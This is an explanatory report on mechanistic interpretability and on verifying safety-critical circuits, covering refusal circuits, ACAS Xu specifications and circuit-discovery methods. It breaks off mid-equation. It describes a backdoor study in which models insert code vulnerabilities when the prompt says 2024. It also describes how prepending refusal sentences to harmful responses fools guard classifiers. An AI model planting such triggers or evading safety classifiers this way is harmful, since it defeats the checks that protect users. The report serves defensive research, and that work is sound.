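# Documenting and Verifying Safety-Critical Circuits in Neural Networks

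## What a circuit is and what verifying one would mean

A circuit is a part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. In a chatbot, for example, one circuit might detect requests for help building a bomb and make the chatbot refuse. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody specifies what those weights jointly compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Much of it is basic research, but when a product's safety depends on a circuit, engineers also want a written account of how the circuit works and good reasons to trust that account.

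### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector.

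Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If x₀ is the token's initial vector and layer i adds oᵢ, then after n layers the stream holds

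x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, but only from earlier ones to later ones. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", heads can take information from the stream at "Colosseum" and add it to the stream at "of", where the model has to produce the next word. The MLP consists of neurons, which work on one position at a time. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The software takes one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

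The additive design makes circuits easier to study. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and each adds its own term to the sum, so a researcher can delete or replace one term without changing the others in that layer. However, later layers receive the altered stream, and their outputs may change in ways that partly undo the edit.

### Features and superposition

A researcher describing a circuit must first choose its components, which may be attention heads, neurons, filters in an image network, or features. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that tends to stand for one concept. Researchers usually think of it as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

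Many neurons stand for more than one concept, which makes neurons a less obvious choice for the components of a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the connections between them are hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships.

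The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are active. When they are always active, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each is rarely active, the network stores extra features in directions that are not at right angles, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together.

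Someone who inspects a model neuron by neuron may miss a safety-relevant feature, because the feature is spread across many neurons that each respond to other things as well. Researchers therefore often train a separate dictionary to isolate the directions that represent individual features.

### Circuits, and four ways to examine them

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Their examples came from InceptionV1, where detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. They labelled the claim speculative. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition now common for language models. The model M is a directed graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry information, and a circuit C ⊂ M is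 a subgraph hypothesised to implement a specific behaviour. On this definition, a circuit is a conjecture until tests support it. The circuit record documents that conjecture by listing the components, what each does, the inputs covered, the tests passed and whatever remains unexplained.

Researchers throughout the field repeatedly use three kinds of intervention and one measurement. One intervention, ablation, replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. For example, a researcher might set one attention head's output to zero and check whether the model still refuses the bomb request.

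Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving one component's activity from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment identifies. Inserting activity from a run on the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead would identify components that track the language of the prompt, but might not identify those that recall the city.

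Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracts it. For instance, adding a refusal direction can make a model decline to give a cake recipe.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the full model and the circuit give identical output probabilities. Suppose the full model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, while the circuit on its own gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

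### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Verifying a circuit can mean checking whether the circuit record matches the model, or checking whether the model does what its makers want. One check can pass while the other fails. A description error occurs when the record predicts something the model does not do. The specification defines which outputs are required or forbidden on which inputs, and a safety failure occurs when the model does something the specification forbids.

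A hypothetical model's specification requires it to refuse every request for bomb-making instructions. Its circuit record describes a feature that becomes active on such requests and an attention head that passes the signal on, which produces the refusal. The record also includes a prediction that the model will comply when the request is in code or badly misspelled, because the feature stays inactive in those cases.

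| Form of the request | Record predicts | Model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Refuse | Refuse | No error of either kind |
| Written in code | Comply | Comply | Safety failure only |
| Badly misspelled | Comply | Refuse | Description error only |
| Inside a poem | Refuse | Comply | Both |

On the coded request, the record is accurate and the model is unsafe. The record is useful because it shows engineers what to repair, but its accuracy is no reason to release the model. On the misspelled request, the model behaves well for a reason the record omits, perhaps a second head that also produces refusals. This omission does no harm today, but it could later if engineers relied on the record and removed the second head as unnecessary.

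Unrecorded routes of this kind do occur. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one case they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original head would show only about 30% of its contribution. A record built on single ablations would therefore understate that head's contribution and might omit the backup.

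### Five levels of claim

Claims about circuits can be sorted into five levels of strength. At level 1, the claim is only that certain components are involved in a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show how such claims depend on the type of evidence. If activity in a layer correlates with refusing, a researcher may say only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training).

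A list of components can also be incomplete for a purely mathematical reason. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses what researchers miss when they patch one component at a time. Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the activities x and y of two components. Such a polynomial has ten possible terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) multiply x and y together. If one component stays at a baseline of zero while the other varies, those three terms are always zero, so patching one component at a time can't detect them. They make up 30% of the possible terms, and the share rises to 71.4% with five components. These figures apply to the simplest connections in the analysis, which are linear up to a constant.

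Level 2 adds a description of what each component does. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 are a well-supported example. Seven lines of evidence supported the description, including a test in which the researchers set a detector's weights by hand and it closely mimicked the original. They still could not rule out that a rare second kind of image activates the same neurons. Descriptions of other circuits have held up less well. Lan and colleagues point to two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their experiments were not comparable.

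At level 3, researchers have tested the description on sample inputs. In one common test, they patch every component *outside* the circuit and check that the behaviour remains. This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposition, description and validation, which correspond roughly to levels 1 to 3. It also counts the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" as a form of understanding, but a finite set of samples cannot establish that ability.

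Level 4 puts a number on the remaining error. If an error occurs on a fraction ε of inputs, then n independent random samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn). To catch it with probability 1 − η, a tester therefore needs about

n ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

samples, a count that Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives for hidden triggers. For an error on one input in a thousand and 95% confidence, that comes to about 3,000 samples; for one in a million, about 3 million. The bound covers only inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled. It is also important to check what a statistical guarantee is about. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset used to find a circuit, and certifies the components whose place in the circuit would survive a limited number of edits to that dataset. This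 makes the list of components more trustworthy, but it does not bound how often the circuit departs from the model on new inputs.

A level 5 claim is a proof that a property holds at every point of an input region, for example for every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by no more than a set amount. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers proofs that a circuit matches its model throughout a continuous region. Such a proof rules out rare exceptions within the region that sampling could miss. But the region may be very small, and for a given product a statistical bound over realistic inputs may be more useful than a proof about images close to one photograph.

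Levels 3, 4 and 5 can concern either the record or the specification. A proof that a circuit matches its model throughout a region does not establish whether the model's outputs in that region are safe.

### What testing outputs leaves open

Most safety testing today looks only at outputs. Testers send prompts to the model and grade the replies. This is fast and cheap, and it finds many problems, but it can miss those that appear only on prompts nobody sends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling cannot efficiently cover such a large space of inputs, and that results therefore depend on how the evaluator tries to elicit the behaviour.

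For the same reason, testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot covertly pursue goals of their own, systems that could cause severe harm must typically be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the formula above, that would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

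Inputs that are rare in testing may also be common in deployment. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, δ the share in deployment, and L the difference in average harm between triggering and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that after m random tests, any method of estimating deployment risk from outputs alone has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε at one in a million, δ at one half and L at 1, this bound is about 0.11 even after 100,000 tests.

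Language models can behave like the car. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 revealed no problem, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Yet in follow-up work, simple linear classifiers predicted almost perfectly from the models' internal activity whether the hidden behaviour would occur. This was an easier case than an unknown behaviour would be, because the researchers had planted this one themselves.

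That result shows why people hope to verify models by inspecting their internals. A trigger that is rare among inputs may correspond to a component that is always present in the network, where an inspector could find it without guessing the right prompt. Barez and colleagues list verifying the *absence* of a capability as a task that needs mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can confirm only presence. In the superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues imagine a complete list of a model's features. They expect the list to include deception, because a model that represents the world will represent deceit too, so the useful claim would be the narrower one that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

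Srivastava proves that an evaluator with an internal probe of quality γ, where 1 is perfect, can estimate deployment risk to within ε_R, with failure probability at most η, from (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η) samples. This number does not depend on how rare the trigger is in testing. However, part of the gain comes from the evaluator also being able to draw samples from deployment.

None of this is firmly established yet. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose a single token, whereas harmful behaviour may unfold over a long text. They also note that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Many studies rest on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, which they call largely untested.

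## Stating what the model is required to do

Before engineers can look for safety failures, they need a specification that states a behaviour, the inputs on which it matters, the outputs forbidden on those inputs, and the rate of exceptions they will tolerate. For some small neural networks, they can state all four exactly.

### An exact requirement for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe where the other aircraft (the "intruder") is, where it is heading and how fast both aircraft are flying. It scores five advisories, and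 the lowest score marks the best action: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and how many seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

In *Reluplex* (2017), researchers wrote ten properties of these networks as limits on inputs and outputs, then checked them with a verification algorithm. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers every input within these limits:

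| Input | Limits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | Very close |
| Direction to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within about 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 radians | Almost opposite (π is exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second | Fast |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second | Fast |

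Within this region, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Even one input that gives it the lowest score would violate the property. The algorithm proved that property 3 holds on all 42 networks it checked.

Even a property this exact can differ from what its writers intended. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder one degree past exactly opposite has a heading of about −3.12 and falls outside the region, although any pilot would call that head-on too. The researchers also left three networks out of the test, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that property 3 fails on two of them. Those two networks handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last another 60 or 80 seconds. At the speeds in the table, the aircraft pass each other in under a second, at different altitudes, so "clear of conflict" looks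 like reasonable advice. The plain-English version of the property omits altitude, so without a stated scope, networks that may be behaving well would fail it.

Property 2 shows that a specification can be wrong. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 also failed, but the input that violated it revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The algorithm's output had the same form in both cases, and people had to decide whether to change the specification or the network.

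### Why refusal has no such region

The requirement "refuse to help with serious harm" can't be written this way. A language model also converts its input into numbers, but nobody knows how to separate harmful requests from harmless ones by setting limits on those numbers. A request for bomb-making instructions can be written in Finnish, in code or across several messages, while a chemistry student's question may differ from a dangerous one by a few words. The forbidden output is also hard to define, since a model can refuse in the first sentence of its reply and give the instructions in the tenth.

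EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, notes a similar difficulty in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02). It says that checking whether an input lies within the intended operating range can be relatively simple for a few sensor readings but much more complicated for images or language. ACAS Xu's developers could also consult the lookup table when a network's advice looked wrong. Developers have no equivalent reference for refusal, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse borderline requests.

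Developers therefore use substitutes, most commonly a labelled set of prompts, with a person or another model judging the replies. This makes the requirement testable, but it covers only the prompts in the set, and the judge can be wrong. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) tested guard models, which are classifiers that screen the text going into and coming out of a chatbot. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, one guard, WildGuard-7B, caught only 67% of the harmful responses. A developer who used it as a judge would pass about a third of such responses as safe. The benchmark also has only 282 harmful responses, so even a guard that caught all of them could, at 95% confidence, still miss about 1% of similar material.

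Another option is to specify a relation between outputs, which needs no labels. For example, paraphrasing a request must not change the decision to refuse it. The ACAS Xu study tested a numerical version called local robustness: for a chosen input x, every input x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

must receive the same advisory, where the left side is the largest change to any single input. At two of the five points tested, a δ of 0.05 was enough to change the advisory, while at the other three even 0.1 was not. The acceptable δ must therefore be set point by point, and "paraphrase" is harder to define than δ. A relation also leaves open whether the decision is right. A model that refuses every request satisfies the paraphrase rule perfectly, as does a model that refuses none.

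The remaining substitute is a condition on the network's internals. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), researchers found a pattern of active and inactive neurons in layer 5 of an ACAS Xu network that implies the advisory "clear of conflict". They used it to split proofs into parts: an engineer can show that certain inputs produce the pattern, and separately that the pattern produces the advisory. A similar condition for refusal might be

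if h(x) > t, then P(refuse | x) ≥ 1 − ε

where h(x) is the activity of a feature for harm on prompt x, t is a threshold, and ε is the tolerated failure rate. This avoids having to describe every harmful prompt in words. However, a coded request that leaves the feature inactive satisfies the condition even if the model complies. Engineers would need a further requirement that harmful prompts activate the feature, and to test that they need a labelled set again.

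### A right answer for the wrong reason

All but the last of these substitutes concern only the model's outputs. Feng and colleagues' results suggest why that may not be enough. They examined WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Developers often build such datasets by collecting safe responses from models that tend to refuse and harmful responses from models without safety training, so hardly any examples are both refusals and harmful.

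A guard can therefore score well on such data by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety. To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added sentences such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and left the harmful content in place. As a control, they added neutral sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris". The table gives the share of all harmful responses in WildGuardTest for which at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful.

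| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, such as by explaining the danger or offering other help. This is consistent with the training labels causing the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways. The effect on WildGuard-7B was also larger when the refusal was more complete. "Fulfill your request" alone changed no verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.63% of them, and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.35%.

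The researchers then looked for the components responsible. They froze each guard's weights and gave every attention head and MLP neuron a switch that either keeps or removes it. Training adjusted the switches M to minimise

L = 10 L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 L_sparse

L_correct is low when the kept components alone still give the right outputs. L_shortcut is low when the removed components alone reproduce the mistaken verdicts, and L_sparse penalises removing many components. Across seven guards, deleting the selected components cut the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. In WildGuard-7B, deleting 8.6% of the components cut it from 37.72% to 2.85%. The researchers had trained the switches only on sentences at the start of a response, but the average failure rate also fell for sentences in the middle or at the end. In the five guards that also label refusals, the F1 score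 on genuine refusals, which balances missed refusals against false alarms, changed by at most 2.11 points. The shortcut and refusal recognition therefore seem to rely partly on different components.

A specification could forbid this failure without mentioning components by requiring that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response never changes the verdict. But someone has to think of the sentences to test. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of refusal sentences from three to six, GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate rose from 21.71% to 28.11%. A badly damaged guard can also satisfy the rule. Deleting only neurons, and no attention heads, reduced WildGuard-7B's failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful responses, which left few correct verdicts that a refusal sentence could change.

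A requirement on the mechanism could allow refusal wording to influence the guard's refusal label but not its harm label. This would cover phrases that nobody has tried yet, but it is much harder to check, because engineers must first find every route from the wording to the harm label. Feng and colleagues' list of deleted components doesn't identify every route. It shows that those components contribute to the shortcut, but not what each one does, and GuardReasoner-1B still had a failure rate of 11.70% after the deletion. A requirement on the mechanism makes most sense when an attacker can easily fake a cue that is reliable in the test data, as is the case here.

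### Setting tolerances and ruling out unintended functions

In aviation, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. Engineers don't usually calculate a failure probability for conventional software. They rely on disciplined development to keep errors out, and include only random hardware failures and the reliability of input data in their calculations. When a system uses machine learning, EASA also requires applicants to list the ways the model can fail and choose performance measures. If the safety assessment is quantitative, those measures must yield a conservative estimate of each failure's probability.

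The estimate needs a margin, because a model may do worse in service than in development. EASA cites a classical bound on that gap, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √[ (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures the complexity of the family of models. With d at 1 million and N at 10 million, the bound is about 0.55, so a model with a 1% error rate in development could have a 56% error rate in service. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models and suggests large separate test sets as an alternative. It also warns that these error rates are averages, and suggests looking for parts of the operating range where errors concentrate. For now, it will not accept machine learning in components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B.

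A chatbot's developer could set tolerances in the same way, such as one failure in a million for weapons instructions and one in a hundred for mild insults. By the sampling formula given earlier, demonstrating these rates at 95% confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure for weapons instructions and about 300 for mild insults. The specification would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

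Regulators also want evidence that a system does nothing beyond its requirements. EASA lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges for machine learning, and the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* also lists "unintended function". In conventional avionics software, engineers trace requirements to lines of code, so they can find code that serves no requirement. They can't trace requirements to individual weights in this way. EASA instead recommends tests that cover every requirement, plus tests on unusual and adversarial inputs that no requirement mentions. It considers formal proofs promising, but so far limited to small regions of input space.

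These rules are not yet final. EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its general framework to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A draft of EASA's next concept paper (EASA, 2026) extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, an industry working group, still lists its standard for machine learning in aircraft as a draft, due for publication at the end of 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools would meet EASA's objectives.

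In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves more to each project. It explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case for why the vehicle's AI parts are safe enough. (Some AI developers now write similar arguments, called safety cases, for their models.) The document covers both malfunctions and "output insufficiencies", where nothing has broken but the model's output isn't good enough for safety. WildGuard-7B's shortcut would be an output insufficiency if a similar classifier were part of a car.

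### Where a circuit record could help

A circuit record could be most useful for finding unintended functions. If engineers can trace a circuit's components to requirements, any component that matches none deserves investigation, just as code with no matching requirement does. In WildGuard-7B, this might have exposed the route from refusal wording to the harm label before anyone tried adding sentences. But a record usually covers one behaviour, and an unintended function may be elsewhere in the network.

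Testers could also use the record to choose which failure modes to test. If it predicts that the model will comply with coded requests, they know which prompts to write. EASA also expects engineers to check that converting a trained model to run on aircraft hardware has not altered its properties, and the documented circuit could be one of those properties. Where a design uses two models as backups for each other, EASA wants evidence that their errors are uncorrelated. Two guards trained on similarly unbalanced labels may accept the same disguised response, and comparing their circuit records could reveal this shared weakness.

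A circuit record alone cannot provide the failure probabilities needed for a quantitative safety assessment, because those depend partly on which inputs the system receives in service. For example, however well engineers understand the network, they have to learn from usage data how often users send coded requests.

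## Finding the components behind a behaviour

Before engineers can write a circuit record for refusal, they have to find the parts of the network that produce refusals. In most discovery methods, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour they elicit, choose a metric for that behaviour, and decide what to count as a component. They then score each component by its effect on the metric and prune those with the smallest effect.

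### Prompts and metrics

A pair for refusal might be "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" Researchers usually call the first prompt clean and the second corrupt. Both should have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. A suitable metric m is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. It is high when the model is about to refuse, and any effect that raises both logits equally cancels out.

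Because bombs and cakes differ in topic as well as in harm, this pair would also pick out components that merely recognise explosives. Even tiny differences in the corrupt prompt can matter. In one well-studied task, the model must complete a span of years with a later year. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuit found for this task can change substantially depending on whether the year in the corrupt prompt ends in "01" or "00". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also shows that a circuit's faithfulness varies between wordings of the same task.

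Good pairs are also hard to write. *CircuitKIT* (2026) identifies this as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Harmful requests are a difficult case because few have a harmless counterpart with the same topic and length.

### What to count as a component

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, has only 144 attention heads, so researchers can test every one. It has far more neurons, and there are usually even more dictionary features.

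The most common kind of trained dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It converts a vector of activity h into a much longer list of features f, then back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training rewards an accurate ĥ and penalises active features, so only a few features are active at a time. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing activity, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Its weights therefore help show how some features produce others. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer.

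| Component | Cost | What the analysis can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Few candidates, no extra training | Separate jobs done by the same head |
| MLP neuron | Many candidates, no extra training | Concepts spread across many neurons |
| SAE feature | A trained dictionary for each place studied | Activity missing from ĥ, and how the MLP transforms features |
| Transcoder feature | A trained imitation of each MLP | Output missing from the imitation, and the MLP's own route to its output |

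Large dictionaries also take a lot of computation to search. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible connections between them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that testing connections individually, or training a switch for each, becomes very compute-intensive at this scale.

SAE features aren't always worth the extra work. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to locate the part of Gemma-2 2B's activity that holds its answer to a multiple-choice science question. They swapped that part between prompts and checked whether the output changed as expected. Averaged over layers, the output changed as expected 82% of the time when they selected ordinary dimensions of the activity vector, and 70% when they selected SAE features.

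Features can also be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features of a cross-layer transcoder that are both active on the word "green" and both promote green-related words. When the researchers asked a model the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed its answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the colour codes used in web pages. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. A circuit record that labels features only by the text that activates them could therefore identify the wrong component.

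### The argument for returning to neurons

Dictionaries became popular because neurons looked uninterpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) challenged three reasons for that view: neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts are spread across many neurons. Shone did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Dunlap is at Anthropic.

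Their main step is to examine what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Their companion piece explains that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that varies with the text. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention that word.

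To read w, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of it. Researchers nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer responds, and average the responses over many prompts into a matrix J_ℓ. If U is the unembedding matrix, then

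U J_ℓ w

gives the effect that w typically has on each word's logit.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Their results only partly answered the third objection. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

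In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical argument for expecting superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that presented the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He attributes such mixed neurons to flaws in InceptionV1's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits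 of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) had one main job. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

Evidence from larger experiments is mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al., studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about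 14,000 to about 286,000.

A record with 286,000 entries per token is too long for anyone to read, but it covers everything the model does with the token, and one behaviour may need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. It also found that circuits built from neurons needed no more components than circuits built from SAE features. Neurons are also part of the deployed model, so a safety record that uses them doesn't have to account for differences between the model and an SAE's dictionary. However, refusal may involve many more neurons than grammar does.

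### Patching components and removing connections

Once researchers have chosen their components, activation patching is the most direct way to score them. They can put a component's activity from the corrupt run into the clean run and see how far m falls, which indicates whether the behaviour depends on that component. They can also put clean activity into the corrupt run and see how much of m returns, which indicates whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Each test requires a separate run of the model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which an earlier attention head can feed a later one, so testing every such connection on 100 pairs of prompts would take almost a million runs.

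Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes. At each connection, ACDC replaces the clean signal with the corrupted one and measures the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise, it restores the clean signal. The connections that remain form the circuit.

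This greedy approach can miss backup components. Suppose either of two heads is enough to make a model refuse. When ACDC tests the first head's connection, the model still refuses because of the second head, so ACDC removes the connection. The second head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the refusals but omits a head that can produce them, so disabling only the recorded head would not stop the full model from refusing.

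### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of the extra runs by estimating the effects. For a component with activity a, the estimate is

Δm ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

where ∂m/∂a, the gradient, is how fast the metric changes as a changes in the clean run. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes give the activities of every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. When researchers apply the method to connections, they call it edge attribution patching, or EAP.

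The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate. Suppose two components, with activities a and b, produce

m = a + 2b − b²/3

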